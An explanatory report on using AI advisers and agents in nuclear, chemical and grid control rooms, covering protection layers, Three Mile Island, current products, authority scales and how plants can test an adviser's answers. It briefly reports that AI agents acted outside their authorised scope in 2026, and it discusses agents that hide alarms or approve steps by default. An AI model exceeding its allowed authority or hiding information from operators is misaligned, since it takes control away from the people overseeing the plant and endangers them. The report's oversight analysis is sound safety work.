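# AI in the control rooms of hazardous plants: how far to trust its advice and how much control to give it

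## How hazardous plants are kept safe, and where AI is used in them now

Nuclear power stations, refineries, chemical works and gas-fired power plants hold large amounts of energy or dangerous material, and small crews run them from control rooms day and night. In the last few years, companies have begun to offer these crews, and the engineers who support them, assistants that use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Most of these assistants are advisers, which give information or recommendations but cannot change the plant themselves. Developers have also proposed agents, AI systems that choose and carry out a series of steps using software tools, which may include tools that send commands to the plant's controls.

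Either kind would enter a workplace that already has an elaborate system for stopping mistakes from becoming accidents, and the operators are part of that system. They spend most of a shift monitoring levels, temperatures, pressures and flows. When a reading drifts, they have to work out why, pick the written procedure that fits, and carry it out, for example by opening a valve, starting a pump or shutting the unit down. The procedures exist so that operators don't have to improvise, but they help only if the diagnosis is right, because a crew that has misread the situation can pick the wrong procedure and carry it out exactly as written.

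### Layers of protection

A distillation column is a tall tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. It becomes dangerous if it overfills, because liquid then rises into pipes that should carry only vapour. Normally, an automatic controller keeps the liquid level at the bottom steady by adjusting a drain valve. If the controller fails and the level climbs, an alarm sounds and an operator has some minutes to cut the feed. If nobody does, a protection system that is separate from the normal controls, with its own sensor and logic, shuts the feed valve. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. Relief valves may back up the trip, and at a nuclear plant the containment building around the reactor does too. The fault that starts such a sequence is called the initiating event, and each barrier that could stop the sequence is called a protection layer.

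Engineers put a number on each layer: its probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that something starts to overfill a hypothetical column 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. The operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. An accident needs all of this to go wrong together, so the frequency is the product:

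0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. If this is also the most the column's owner will tolerate, the column just meets its target. If the operator's response then fails 1 time in 5 instead of 1 in 10, the accident frequency doubles and the column no longer meets the target.

The international standard IEC 61508 and its companion for the process industries, IEC 61511, define four safety integrity levels (SILs) for automatic safety functions. Each level applies to a whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or breaker at the end. The following bands apply to low-demand functions, which are needed no more than once a year.

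| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | fails between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | fails between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | fails between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

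The invented column's trip has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100, which is the best in the SIL 1 range. To claim any SIL, the supplier and the plant must also show that they controlled mistakes in design and software. Such a mistake is in every copy of the equipment, so a spare copy gives no protection against it.

Operators have no safety integrity level, but analysts usually assume that a trained person who gets a clear alarm and has enough time will still fail about 1 time in 10. They rarely accept a much lower failure rate. The operator's response is therefore typically the weakest layer of protection in the analysis, and it is the layer that an AI adviser would change, for better or worse.

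The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. A faulty sensor that feeds the controller, the alarm and the trip would defeat all three at once. An operator can have the same effect. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 overfills, the operator believes the column is running dry and overrides the trip to keep the feed flowing. Those cases alone would produce 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years, which is ten times what the owner tolerates. A better trip would not help, because the operator would override it too. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

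### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls that pressure. The plant had responded as designed up to this point, but the valve stuck open when it should have closed, 13 seconds into the event.

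During the Three Mile Island accident, control-room instruments indicated that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The panel light showed only that the electrical power holding the valve open had gone off. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts this among the root causes in its summary of the accident, because a "command to close" signal is no adequate substitute for measuring the valve's position.

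The crew now had conflicting readings. Pressure was falling, which suggested a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which they had been trained to read as a sign that the circuit had plenty of water, and the reactor vessel had no level instrument to check this against. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and pushed about 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. The operators had learned never to let the circuit fill completely, because its pressure then becomes hard to control, so within a few minutes one of them stopped one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level on the panel stayed high while the core was losing its water.

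Throughout the accident, the crew had evidence that they had misunderstood the situation. The pipe downstream of the relief valve reached 285°F, and a written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe had run hot for a long time because of a small leak, so the crew discounted the reading. More than a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and one operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The open valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until somebody had a backup valve closed. Witnesses disagree about whether the idea came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift or an engineer on a conference call, but both were new to the problem.

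Part of the core melted, although the NRC found no detectable health effects from the small radioactive releases. The accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps alone. The automatic layer worked, but the crew misdiagnosed the problem and turned it down, so multiplying the layers' failure probabilities as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

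Eight days later the regulator, the NRC, listed six potential human, design and mechanical failures behind the damage in its *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Reforms over the following years addressed all three kinds. According to the NRC, they included new training and staffing requirements, better instruments and controls, and plants better able to shut down automatically. Under the old emergency procedures, a crew had to identify the accident before it could choose the right procedure. The newer ones start from symptoms, such as pressure, temperature and whether the core is being cooled, and the crew works to restore safe conditions whatever the cause. Control rooms gained a direct indication of relief-valve position and a single display of the readings most important for safety. Each shift also gained a technical adviser, an engineer who assesses the whole plant in an emergency instead of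 operating the controls.

The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly because a warning from an earlier incident had not reached other plants. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water, though they caught the mistake in time. Similar accidents have happened outside the nuclear industry. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a crew overfilled a distillation tower during start-up while the level instrument showed the level falling, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

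An AI adviser might have helped at Three Mile Island. If it had access to both the pipe temperature and the procedure, it could have compared them in the first minutes, and if it searched old incident reports, it could have found the one from Davis-Besse. But an adviser that took the valve's position from the same panel signal, or from an operator who typed in that the valve had closed, would have started with the same false belief as the crew. A well-written answer based on that belief would have made the crew's mistake harder to correct.

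### Language models, retrieval and tools

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next word or fragment of a word, while training software adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training on example answers and people's ratings of answers makes it respond to questions. It still produces each response one word or fragment at a time, based on what is likely to follow all the text so far.

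That process does not, by itself, check the sentence against the plant. "The high-level trip is set at 85 per cent" and "the high-level trip is set at 90 per cent" are equally good English. If the training text contained nothing about this column, the model may well produce one of them anyway, in the same confident tone it uses when it is right. This is usually called hallucination, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains as AI generating false or misleading information. Specialist vocabulary makes the problem worse. Oak Ridge describes how Atomic Canyon, a California company that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, tried off-the-shelf models on nuclear documents and found that they repeatedly had trouble with the jargon.

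The common remedy is retrieval. Before the model writes an answer, a program searches a fixed collection of documents for the passages closest to the question and adds them to the model's input. Atomic Canyon's search models, called FERMI, turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar lists. An engineer who asks about a pump "cavitating" can then find a report that describes the problem only as "loss of suction". The company trained FERMI on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

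Retrieval gives the model source text to work from and lets the reader check the answer against a cited page. *Natural Language Processing in the Nuclear Industry* (Fayyaz, Elouataoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, includes retrieval among the techniques that researchers have proposed for making such systems more accurate and easier to interpret. But the search can miss the document that governs the case, or fetch a revision that the plant has since replaced. The model can also misstate a passage that the search found correctly, and the citation helps only if the reader opens it.

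Language models are also unreliable at producing numbers. Tool use addresses this by having the model write a structured request that names a program and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the program and returns the result. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant of this sort for operators of a national electricity grid. They tested it on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model that takes in operational measurements. An operator asks a question in plain language, the language model picks an analysis from an approved list and fills in the inputs, and fixed software does the calculation. Other software checks each request and inserts every number in the final answer directly from the calculated results, rather than leaving the model to write it.

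Across 590 runs, the assistant chose the right tool 96.5 per cent of the time and completed 93.7 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers removed the checking software, only 39.2 per cent of the same model's answers gave numbers supported by calculated results. The researchers wrote the 118 test tasks themselves, so the success rate may not hold in another control room. The difference between the two set-ups is more informative, because only the software around the model changed. Even with that software, the assistant failed about 1 task in 16, and correct figures from the wrong analysis can still mislead an operator.

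### Where AI stands in late 2026

American nuclear plants have taken up language models faster than their reputation for caution would suggest. Nearly all of the 94 US power reactors have been offered AI tools this year and most have accepted, according to a report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes. But humans oversee the two main products, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", according to the same report. Much of their work is paperwork. Plants have to document their response to every problem, even a crack in the sidewalk, and someone has to look up how the plant dealt with the last similar one.

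The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) is the product with the widest reach. Atomic Canyon (2026) made it available to the whole North American nuclear fleet on 18 August, after a six-month pilot. INPO, EPRI (a research institute) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (a trade association) helped to develop it. Atomic Canyon's chief executive told Axios that these three industry bodies had chosen the company through a competitive solicitation (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026).

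NIVA has two working parts. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and cites the source records. The other searches operating experience, meaning reports of what has gone wrong at other plants, including INPO's own collection, and lets the user ask follow-up questions about what it finds. This is the kind of knowledge from Davis-Besse that did not reach Three Mile Island. A third part, for troubleshooting, is in development, with a pilot due before the end of the year. It will guide users through technical questions, a step from finding documents towards recommending what to do.

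NIVA has no access to plant systems, so it can affect a reactor only through the people who use it. That effect could still be significant. Axios says the tool will help plant operators make better-informed decisions, and an operator who gets a wrong answer about a procedure could act on it at the controls. Atomic Canyon gave no figure for how often the answers are correct when it announced the launch.

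Atomic Canyon also sells a version that works inside a single plant. According to World Nuclear News, it connects to the plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. In November 2024, the company announced an installation at Diablo Canyon in California, which it described as the first generative AI system on site at a US nuclear plant.

Other tools come closer to live operation. Nuclearn, an Arizona company whose products are used by more than 65 US organisations by its own count, launched Equipment AI in July. The tool combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose faults and tell real alarms from nuisance ones as they occur. Nuclearn (2026) says that several nuclear plants already use it and that they respond to alarms and reach diagnoses faster. By the company's description, Equipment AI does not change anything in the plant,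 but it does take in plant data and suggest what is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such tools stay away from operations. Nuclearn also reports only gains in speed. It would be more useful to know how often the tool's diagnosis is right, since the crew at Three Mile Island reached a diagnosis quickly but got it wrong. The company's launch statement does not include that figure.

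In August the same company announced a collaboration with GSE Solutions, which makes the simulators that nuclear operators train on. Instructors will get AI tools to write exercises and summarise trainees' performance. Separately, Nuclearn (2026) plans to use simulator data to build "AI-assisted operator decision support", which would be an adviser in the full sense.

Research laboratories have been working on diagnosis for longer. Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, has a tool called PRO-AID that monitors plant equipment and identifies faults using automated reasoning, which follows explicit logical rules. A language model then explains the result to the staff but, as in the Greek grid assistant, leaves the technical work to other software. No commercial nuclear plant was using PRO-AID as of April 2025, according to Mint's *Nuclear power is back*, and an Argonne engineer told Mint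 that for older plants the benefit does not always obviously justify the cost.

Outside the nuclear industry, the use of AI varies more. Equipment vendors, including GE Vernova, supply assistants for gas-fired plants, and in the chemical industry an AI controller has run part of a working distillation column. AI for grid control rooms is mostly at the research stage. Mylonas and colleagues compare seven earlier systems, including one that interprets alarms and several that run power-flow calculations on request. Some of these were tried on standard test networks or on a synthetic version of the Texas grid, where the data are cleaner than what a real control room receives.

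A shortage of experienced people is pushing all these industries in the same direction. Ahmed Wafi, a director of industrial automation at the equipment maker Schneider Electric, says in POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* that roughly 40 per cent of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade. He would use AI to keep some of what they know. It would first make recommendations for engineers and operators to review, then take over automatic control one control loop at a time.

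## Defining the AI's authority: advice, approval or action

A plant that handed control to AI in stages, as Ahmed Wafi proposes, would need to know at every moment how far the handover had gone. The plant therefore has to write down the system's authority, meaning what the system can technically do, and what the plant formally permits it to do, without a person's decision. It has to do this before judging whether the AI is good enough, because the answer depends on how much authority the AI has. A tool that finds the right page of a manual 19 times out of 20 may be well worth having, but one with the same success rate that adjusted a distillation column every five minutes would make about five wrong adjustments in an eight-hour shift.

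### Three scales and what they leave out

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people should share control of remote undersea vehicles with a computer. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels as restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

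| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
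| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

An AI that only gives advice works at Level 2, 3 or 4. Level 5 is the first at which the computer can act on the plant, but it needs a person's approval. At Level 6, the computer acts unless a person stops it.

The column's automatic trip, which shuts the feed valve and reports that it has done so, sits at about Level 7. Engineers have trusted such devices for decades, so a high level can't be dangerous in itself. The trip can do only one thing, under one condition, but the scale doesn't account for how narrow a device's task is. It doesn't account for consequences either, since a small change in a target level and the shutdown of a reactor could both be Level 7. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the computer reports afterwards, which matters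 to the crew but does not limit what the computer can do.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a profile of four settings instead of a single number. An adviser that reads the column's instruments, diagnoses a rising level and suggests cutting the feed is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, less so in choosing an action, and not at all in carrying it out. They wanted designers to judge a profile first by its effect on the people who work with the system, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They put people first because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

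The profile still describes only one pass from information to action. An agent may make dozens of passes, each building on the result of the last. The four settings don't show how many passes it makes before a person checks, or who set its goal.

A profile also doesn't reliably predict how a crew will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on studies of operators in realistic process-control simulators, agree with another researcher that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens. Researchers still use levels of automation, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recently applied them to the decisions of operators in nuclear control rooms. The levels are useful for describing a design, but they don't show whether it will work.

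The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261) has a shorter scale made for nuclear plants. Level 0 means no AI. At Level 1, AI provides operational guidance, help with paperwork or similar support that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, its recommendations could affect them, and a person vets each one before carrying it out. At Level 3, the AI makes decisions and operates equipment under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without relying on a person. The NRC calls these levels "notional" and adds that higher ones may require greater scrutiny, so classifying a product as Level 1 does not authorize its use.

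The plan also explains why the trip deserves more trust than its place on the older scale suggests. The NRC uses "automation" for a system that acts on predefined rules, such as a reactor protection system that operates when a reading passes a limit. In an "autonomous" system, an algorithm trained on data determines when the system acts and what it does. Engineers can read a rule and test it at its limit, but they can't do the same with billions of numbers set by training.

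Two of the boundaries between the NRC's levels are hard to apply. Whether an answer "would not affect" safety depends on who reads it and when, so the same software could be at Level 1 in an office and Level 2 in a control room. An agent that carries out each step after a person approves it also fits neither Level 2, where a person carries out the steps, nor Level 3, where the algorithm makes the decisions. This gap matters because cautious plant managers would probably try step-by-step approval first.

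### Telling an adviser from an agent

Four plainer questions are more useful for defining the AI's authority. Can the system write to the controls? How many steps does it take between one human decision and the next? Can the plant undo those steps? Who chooses the system's goals and tools? A system can look cautious on one question and alarming on another.

To confirm that an AI adviser cannot write to the controls, a plant has to check the adviser's accounts and network connections, because the screen may show only part of what it can do. If an assistant signs in through an engineer's account that can change controller settings, it has the technical authority to change them too, even if its screen has no button for doing so. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other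 agencies from seven countries, recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, distinct from any user or ordinary machine. The agencies also note that vendors now build AI into control equipment. They want plants to demand details of these features and to keep the ability to switch some of them off. Otherwise, an upgrade could give an AI system more authority without anyone at the plant having decided to.

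Systems that can write to the controls differ in how closely they connect to the equipment. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of research, describe four ways for a language model to enter a control loop. On the column they would look like this:

- As an interpreter, the model turns instructions or shift logs into a goal or an estimate that the controller can use.
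- As a supervisor, it sets the target level, and the ordinary controller moves the valve.
- As a planner, it breaks a job such as start-up into steps.
- As an in-loop policy, it moves the valve itself.

The more closely the AI is connected to the plant's controls, the weaker the guarantees engineers can give. Du and Chan base this ordering on what current methods can prove, and they consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's main open problem. The ordering therefore reflects how much assurance is available, not measured accident rates.

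A guarantee of stability means only that the controller brings the level to its target, or close to it, and keeps it there, whether or not that target is safe. If the model sets the target at 95 per cent, a stable controller will fill the column to that level, so a model that only sets targets can still start an accident.

Language models can also write a controller's code during design. Du and Chan find that this use offers the strongest guarantees, because engineers can verify the finished code by established methods before putting it into service. A model used this way has no authority over the running plant, but it would gain some if it could later revise the code in service.

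The number of steps between human decisions matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and that its errors are independent. It would complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one run in five would contain a wrong step. A supervisor who checked only the final result might not know which step had caused the problem. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

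Du and Chan treat speed as a separate dimension. A language model takes seconds or minutes to respond, so each new setting is based on readings at least that old. A reading that is half a minute old may be good enough for a column that takes ten minutes to overfill. If the model doesn't respond at all, the controller keeps the last setting it received, which could become dangerous if the feed changes and nobody notices that the model has stopped responding.

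Whether operators can undo an action depends on time as well as equipment. They can return a target level to its old value in a moment, but the liquid that has since entered the column still has to drain away, and any that has gone up the vapour pipe has already caused damage. Opening a vent to the air is irreversible from the start. A shutdown is usually the safe choice, but restarting is also risky, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. For each action, the people running the plant have to compare the time it takes to notice and reverse a mistake with the time the mistake takes to cause harm.

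An agent differs most from older automation in its goals and tools. The assistant for the Greek grid can take only the actions on its approved list. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no such list, because it can make tools that its owner never considered. Its goals can be just as open. An agent told to "increase output" has to work out which limits matter, while one told to "keep the level between 40 and 60 per cent" has little to interpret.

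A written instruction is not enough by itself to keep an AI agent within limits. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. These reports don't provide a failure rate that a plant could use in its calculations, but they are a good reason to treat everything that an agent's accounts and connections allow it to do as part of its authority, regardless of its instructions.

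### Writing the statement

The statement should also include who will use the AI and when. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden human-factors project in Norway, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, and counts the human operators as part of it. A language model that searches old incident reports for an engineer planning next year's maintenance is outside the loop, and the engineer has time to check the results. If the plant connects the same search to a system that advises the crew during an upset, the search becomes part of the loop, and Bye would treat it like any other advisory system in the control room. The software could be identical in both uses, so a statement that gives only the product's name and version would not show the difference.

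Here is what two such statements might contain for the column. All the limits are invented.

| | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it, and when | Control-room operators, after a level alarm | Control-room operators, in steady running only |
| What it can read | Level, feed and temperature readings, and current procedures | The same |
| What it can write to | Nothing | Target level, from 40 to 60 per cent, and feed rate, from 90 to 110 per cent of normal |
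| Steps between human decisions | One answer | One change every five minutes, with a review each hour |
| How the plant undoes its work | The operator ignores the answer or reverses the action taken | One button restores the previous settings and disconnects the agent |
| Who chooses goals and tools | The operator asks, and the system searches approved documents | An engineer sets both, and the agent can't add to them |
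| If it stops working | The crew follows the normal procedure | An alarm sounds, and the operator takes over the settings |

Engineers would have to check the agent's limits in combination as well as individually. The limits look tight, and each may be harmless on its own, but a feed of 110 per cent could bring in liquid faster than the drain valve can remove it, particularly if the valve is partly blocked.

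### An adviser that hides alarms, and an agent that asks permission

Some systems are hard to classify even with a statement like this. The crew at Three Mile Island would have welcomed a tool that picked out the important alarms, and Bye suggests that language models might help with this by supplementing the operators' own analysis. Such a tool would be hard to classify if it also decided which alarms the crew sees at all.

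An AI tool that filters alarms counts as an adviser because it sends no commands to the controls. The usual safeguard on an adviser is that a person can reject its advice, but operators can't do that when the tool hides an alarm and they never see it. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the tool automates almost all of the information gathering and analysis but none of the action. The NRC's Level 2 requires a person to vet recommendations that could affect safety, and the crew can't vet the tool's decision to hide an alarm if they don't know about it.

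The column gives an idea of the cost. If the tool hides the high-level alarm in 1 overfilling out of 20, and the operator always fails in those cases, the operator's overall failure rate is:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

That is up from 0.1, so accidents become 45 per cent more frequent unless the tool helps enough in the other 19 cases to make up for it. A tool that sorted the alarms by importance but left them all on the screen would avoid most of this problem. An alarm tool's authority statement should therefore specify whether the tool can hide an alarm or only move it down the list.

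In the opposite case, the agent asks permission before every change to the column, displaying the proposed step and giving the operator ten seconds to respond. The plant has to find out what the agent does if the operator doesn't respond, because that determines whether a person really makes every decision. The arrangement is Level 5 on the older scale if the agent drops the step and Level 6 if it goes ahead. At Level 6, an operator who misses the prompt while on the telephone approves the change by default.

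Even at Level 5, ten seconds is barely enough time to read the proposal, let alone check the level trend and compare a second instrument. With one change every five minutes, the operator would review 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and nearly all of them would be fine. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. This arrangement leaves very little room for insight, so the plant should treat the system as an agent acting on its own until a test shows that operators stop the bad steps.

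Such a test has to measure the share of dangerous proposals that operators reject. Suppose that five times a year the agent proposes a step that would overfill the column, and the operator rejects four of these proposals. The operator who approves the other one must also respond when the alarm sounds, and may be slow to believe that the step was wrong.

CISA offers a simpler general rule, that plants should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Read literally, the first part would allow the ten-second agent. Whether the agent satisfied the second part would depend on whether it or the human was really making the decision.

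### What authority does to the accident frequency

Without AI, the column just meets its owner's target of one accident in 10,000 years. The accident rate is the number of overfillings per year multiplied by the failure rates of the operator and the trip. An AI adviser and an AI agent change different parts of this calculation. The table shows several possibilities, all with invented figures.

| What changes | Accidents per year | One accident in about | Compared with no AI |
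|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years | the same |
| Adviser cuts the operator's failure rate to 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 | 20,000 years | half |
| Adviser raises the operator's failure rate to 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003 | 3,300 years | 3 times |
| Agent causes one extra overfilling a year | 1.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0011 | 910 years | 11 times |

If crews consult the adviser only after the alarm, it changes only the operator's failure rate. Good advice could halve the accident frequency, while advice that misled or delayed the crew could triple it. At worst, the operator would always fail, and the column would have an accident once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as before. This limit no longer applies if the crew also asks for advice in normal running, because bad advice could then cause additional overfillings.

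An agent can add such events directly, and nothing in the calculation limits how many. One extra overfilling a year takes the total from 0.1 to 1.1, and accidents become eleven times as frequent. To get back to the owner's target with the same operators, the trip could fail no more often than:

0.0001 ÷ (1.1 × 0.1) = 0.00091, or about 1 time in 1,100

The present trip is SIL 1, but the new requirement falls in the SIL 3 band, so the plant would probably have to replace the trip to install the agent.

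At one change every five minutes, the agent makes about 105,000 changes a year. If it caused one overfilling a year, it would still be avoiding this mistake more than 99.999 per cent of the time. If the owner would accept a rise of a tenth in the accident frequency, the agent could cause no more than one overfilling in 100 years, or one in roughly 10 million changes.

An agent might also prevent some of the overfillings that happen now, and the assessment should count those. If it prevented all of them but caused a new one every ten years, the accident frequency would not change. The plant would need evidence of how many overfillings the agent prevents and how many it causes, but the existing overfillings are so rare that it could take years to learn whether the agent was preventing them.

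All these results assume that the layers fail independently, which an AI system can easily undermine. Suppose that the agent which overfills the column once a year also manages the alarm display, and that its mistaken picture of the column leads it to hide the alarm each time. The operator never gets a chance to respond to those overfillings, so only the trip is left:

(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (1 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.0101 accidents a year

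That is one accident in about 99 years, or 101 times the original frequency, although the trip is as reliable and the operator as competent as before. If the agent could also change the trip's settings, even the remaining factor of 0.01 would be in doubt.

Bye raises the same concern when he asks about hidden links between systems and common-cause failures that nobody has thought of. He would trust a trained controller more if its inputs and outputs were confined, and if ordinary safety systems could deal with the consequences when it failed. For the column, that means listing every sensor, network connection and piece of software that the AI shares with the alarm, the operator's display or the trip. If they share anything, the plant can't simply multiply their failure rates.

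## Measuring whether the advice is correct

An adviser could halve the column's accident frequency or triple it, so the plant has to find out how good the advice is. A supplier's overall accuracy figure isn't enough to show this, because most of the staff's questions are routine. An adviser could answer nearly all of those correctly and still give bad advice in the few situations that can lead to an accident.

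There is also no accepted standard test. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reported a gap in standardised benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions, for AI products in nuclear plants. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, planned to develop a suite to fill it. A shared suite would help buyers compare products, although Atomic Canyon, which is helping to write this one, sells such products. The suite couldn't cover each plant's own valves, alarms and procedures, so a plant also has to build its own test.

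### Building the test

The testers first list the questions and faults the adviser will face. They take the questions people ask from shift logs, alarm records and incident reports, and they use the plant's hazard analysis to add faults that may never have happened there. For the column, the list would include a failed level controller, a blocked drain valve, a surge in the feed and a level sensor that reads low. The testers try each fault alone and then in combination, because the accident at Three Mile Island involved both a stuck valve and a misleading light.

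Many of the test cases should involve failed instruments. The testers might freeze the level reading at 50 per cent while the feed runs well above the drain flow. The level and flow readings can't both be right for long, and a good adviser would point this out instead of reporting that the level is normal. In other cases, the documents should not contain the answer, so that the correct response is to refuse to answer.

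Engineers and experienced operators should write the correct answers before they see anything the adviser produces. If the plant has a simulator, they can use it to check that their recommended action brings the level down. The answers should not come from a language model, least of all from the one under test, because a mistake shared by the model and the answer key would be scored as correct.

Human experts are also needed where automatic checks have nothing to compare against. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes an INL framework that pairs automated checks with human review at each stage, from preparing a model's data to monitoring it in service. One example is a project to digitise the records of 52 historic research reactors. Many of these records predate standard classification, so specialists have to sort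 them before software can check anything. Unusual plant faults present much the same problem, since automatic checks lack a reference for them too.

The testers then put each case to the adviser several times in different words. One version might be a full sentence, another a hurried fragment, and a third might use the crew's nickname for the valve. Changing a word can make the search software find a different passage, which can change the answer. At least one version should contain a false assumption, because an operator who has misread the situation will ask the question that way. An example is "The column is running dry, how do I raise the level?"

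Testers score an answer by working out what would have happened to the plant if the operator had followed it. During an overfill, an answer that recommends cutting the feed but cites the wrong page contains a harmless error, while one that recommends closing the drain valve is dangerous, even if it explains everything else well. The testers should count harmless and dangerous errors separately, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model or the plant changes the documents.

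### What to count

Five measures cover most of what a plant needs to know about the answers. Each can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | What the testers count | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice rate | The share of cases in which following the adviser would leave the plant less safe than the correct response | The test may contain too few hard cases |
| Omissions | Answers that leave out a necessary step or warning | Every statement in the answer may be true |
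| Consistency | Cases in which every wording leads to the same recommended action | The adviser may be wrong every time |
| Abstention | Cases the adviser refuses, divided into justified and unjustified refusals | Refusing hard cases makes the remaining answers look better |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers | The same confidence on every answer can match the average without helping anyone |

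An omission also counts towards the wrong-advice rate if it would leave the plant less safe. Omissions need their own line because a reader who checks each sentence of the advice against the manual won't find them.

The mix of cases can change the wrong-advice rate more than any improvement to the model. Suppose that an adviser for the column gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of overfills when the level sensor works and in 60 per cent when it has failed. If 1 test case in 20 has a failed sensor, the measured rate is:

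0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0395, or about 4 per cent

But a failed sensor might be behind 1 in 5 of the overfills that actually happen at the plant. The rate is then:

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.128, or about 13 per cent

An operator who always followed this adviser would fail more often than the 1 time in 10 assumed for an operator working without it. The plant should publish results for each kind of fault, and any average it quotes should be weighted by how often each kind occurs. Real operators reject some bad advice and misunderstand some good advice, so even the weighted average doesn't measure their failure rate. A few hundred cases can show that an adviser is poor, but they are too few to prove that it is almost never wrong.

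Refusals to answer can also distort the result. Suppose an adviser gives dangerous advice in 10 of 200 cases, and the supplier then adjusts it to refuse the 100 hardest. If only 2 dangerous answers remain, the rate of dangerous advice falls from 5 per cent of all cases to 1 per cent. This improves safety if the crew can manage the refused cases without help, but those are probably the cases for which the plant wanted an adviser.

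Asking about each case in several wordings shows whether the adviser's dangerous answers are concentrated in a few situations or scattered across many. Suppose 100 cases are each worded five ways, and 25 of the 500 answers are dangerous. If all 25 come from the same five cases, engineers can identify those situations and not use the adviser in them. If they come from 25 different cases, there is no obvious situation to exclude, although asking a second time in different words would often reveal the disagreement.

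Calibration matters because operators may use the adviser's stated confidence to decide how much to check. If an adviser gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and only 70 are right, operators who rely on that figure will skip checks they needed to make. Testers should measure calibration separately for failed instruments and unfamiliar faults, where confidence is most likely to be misplaced.

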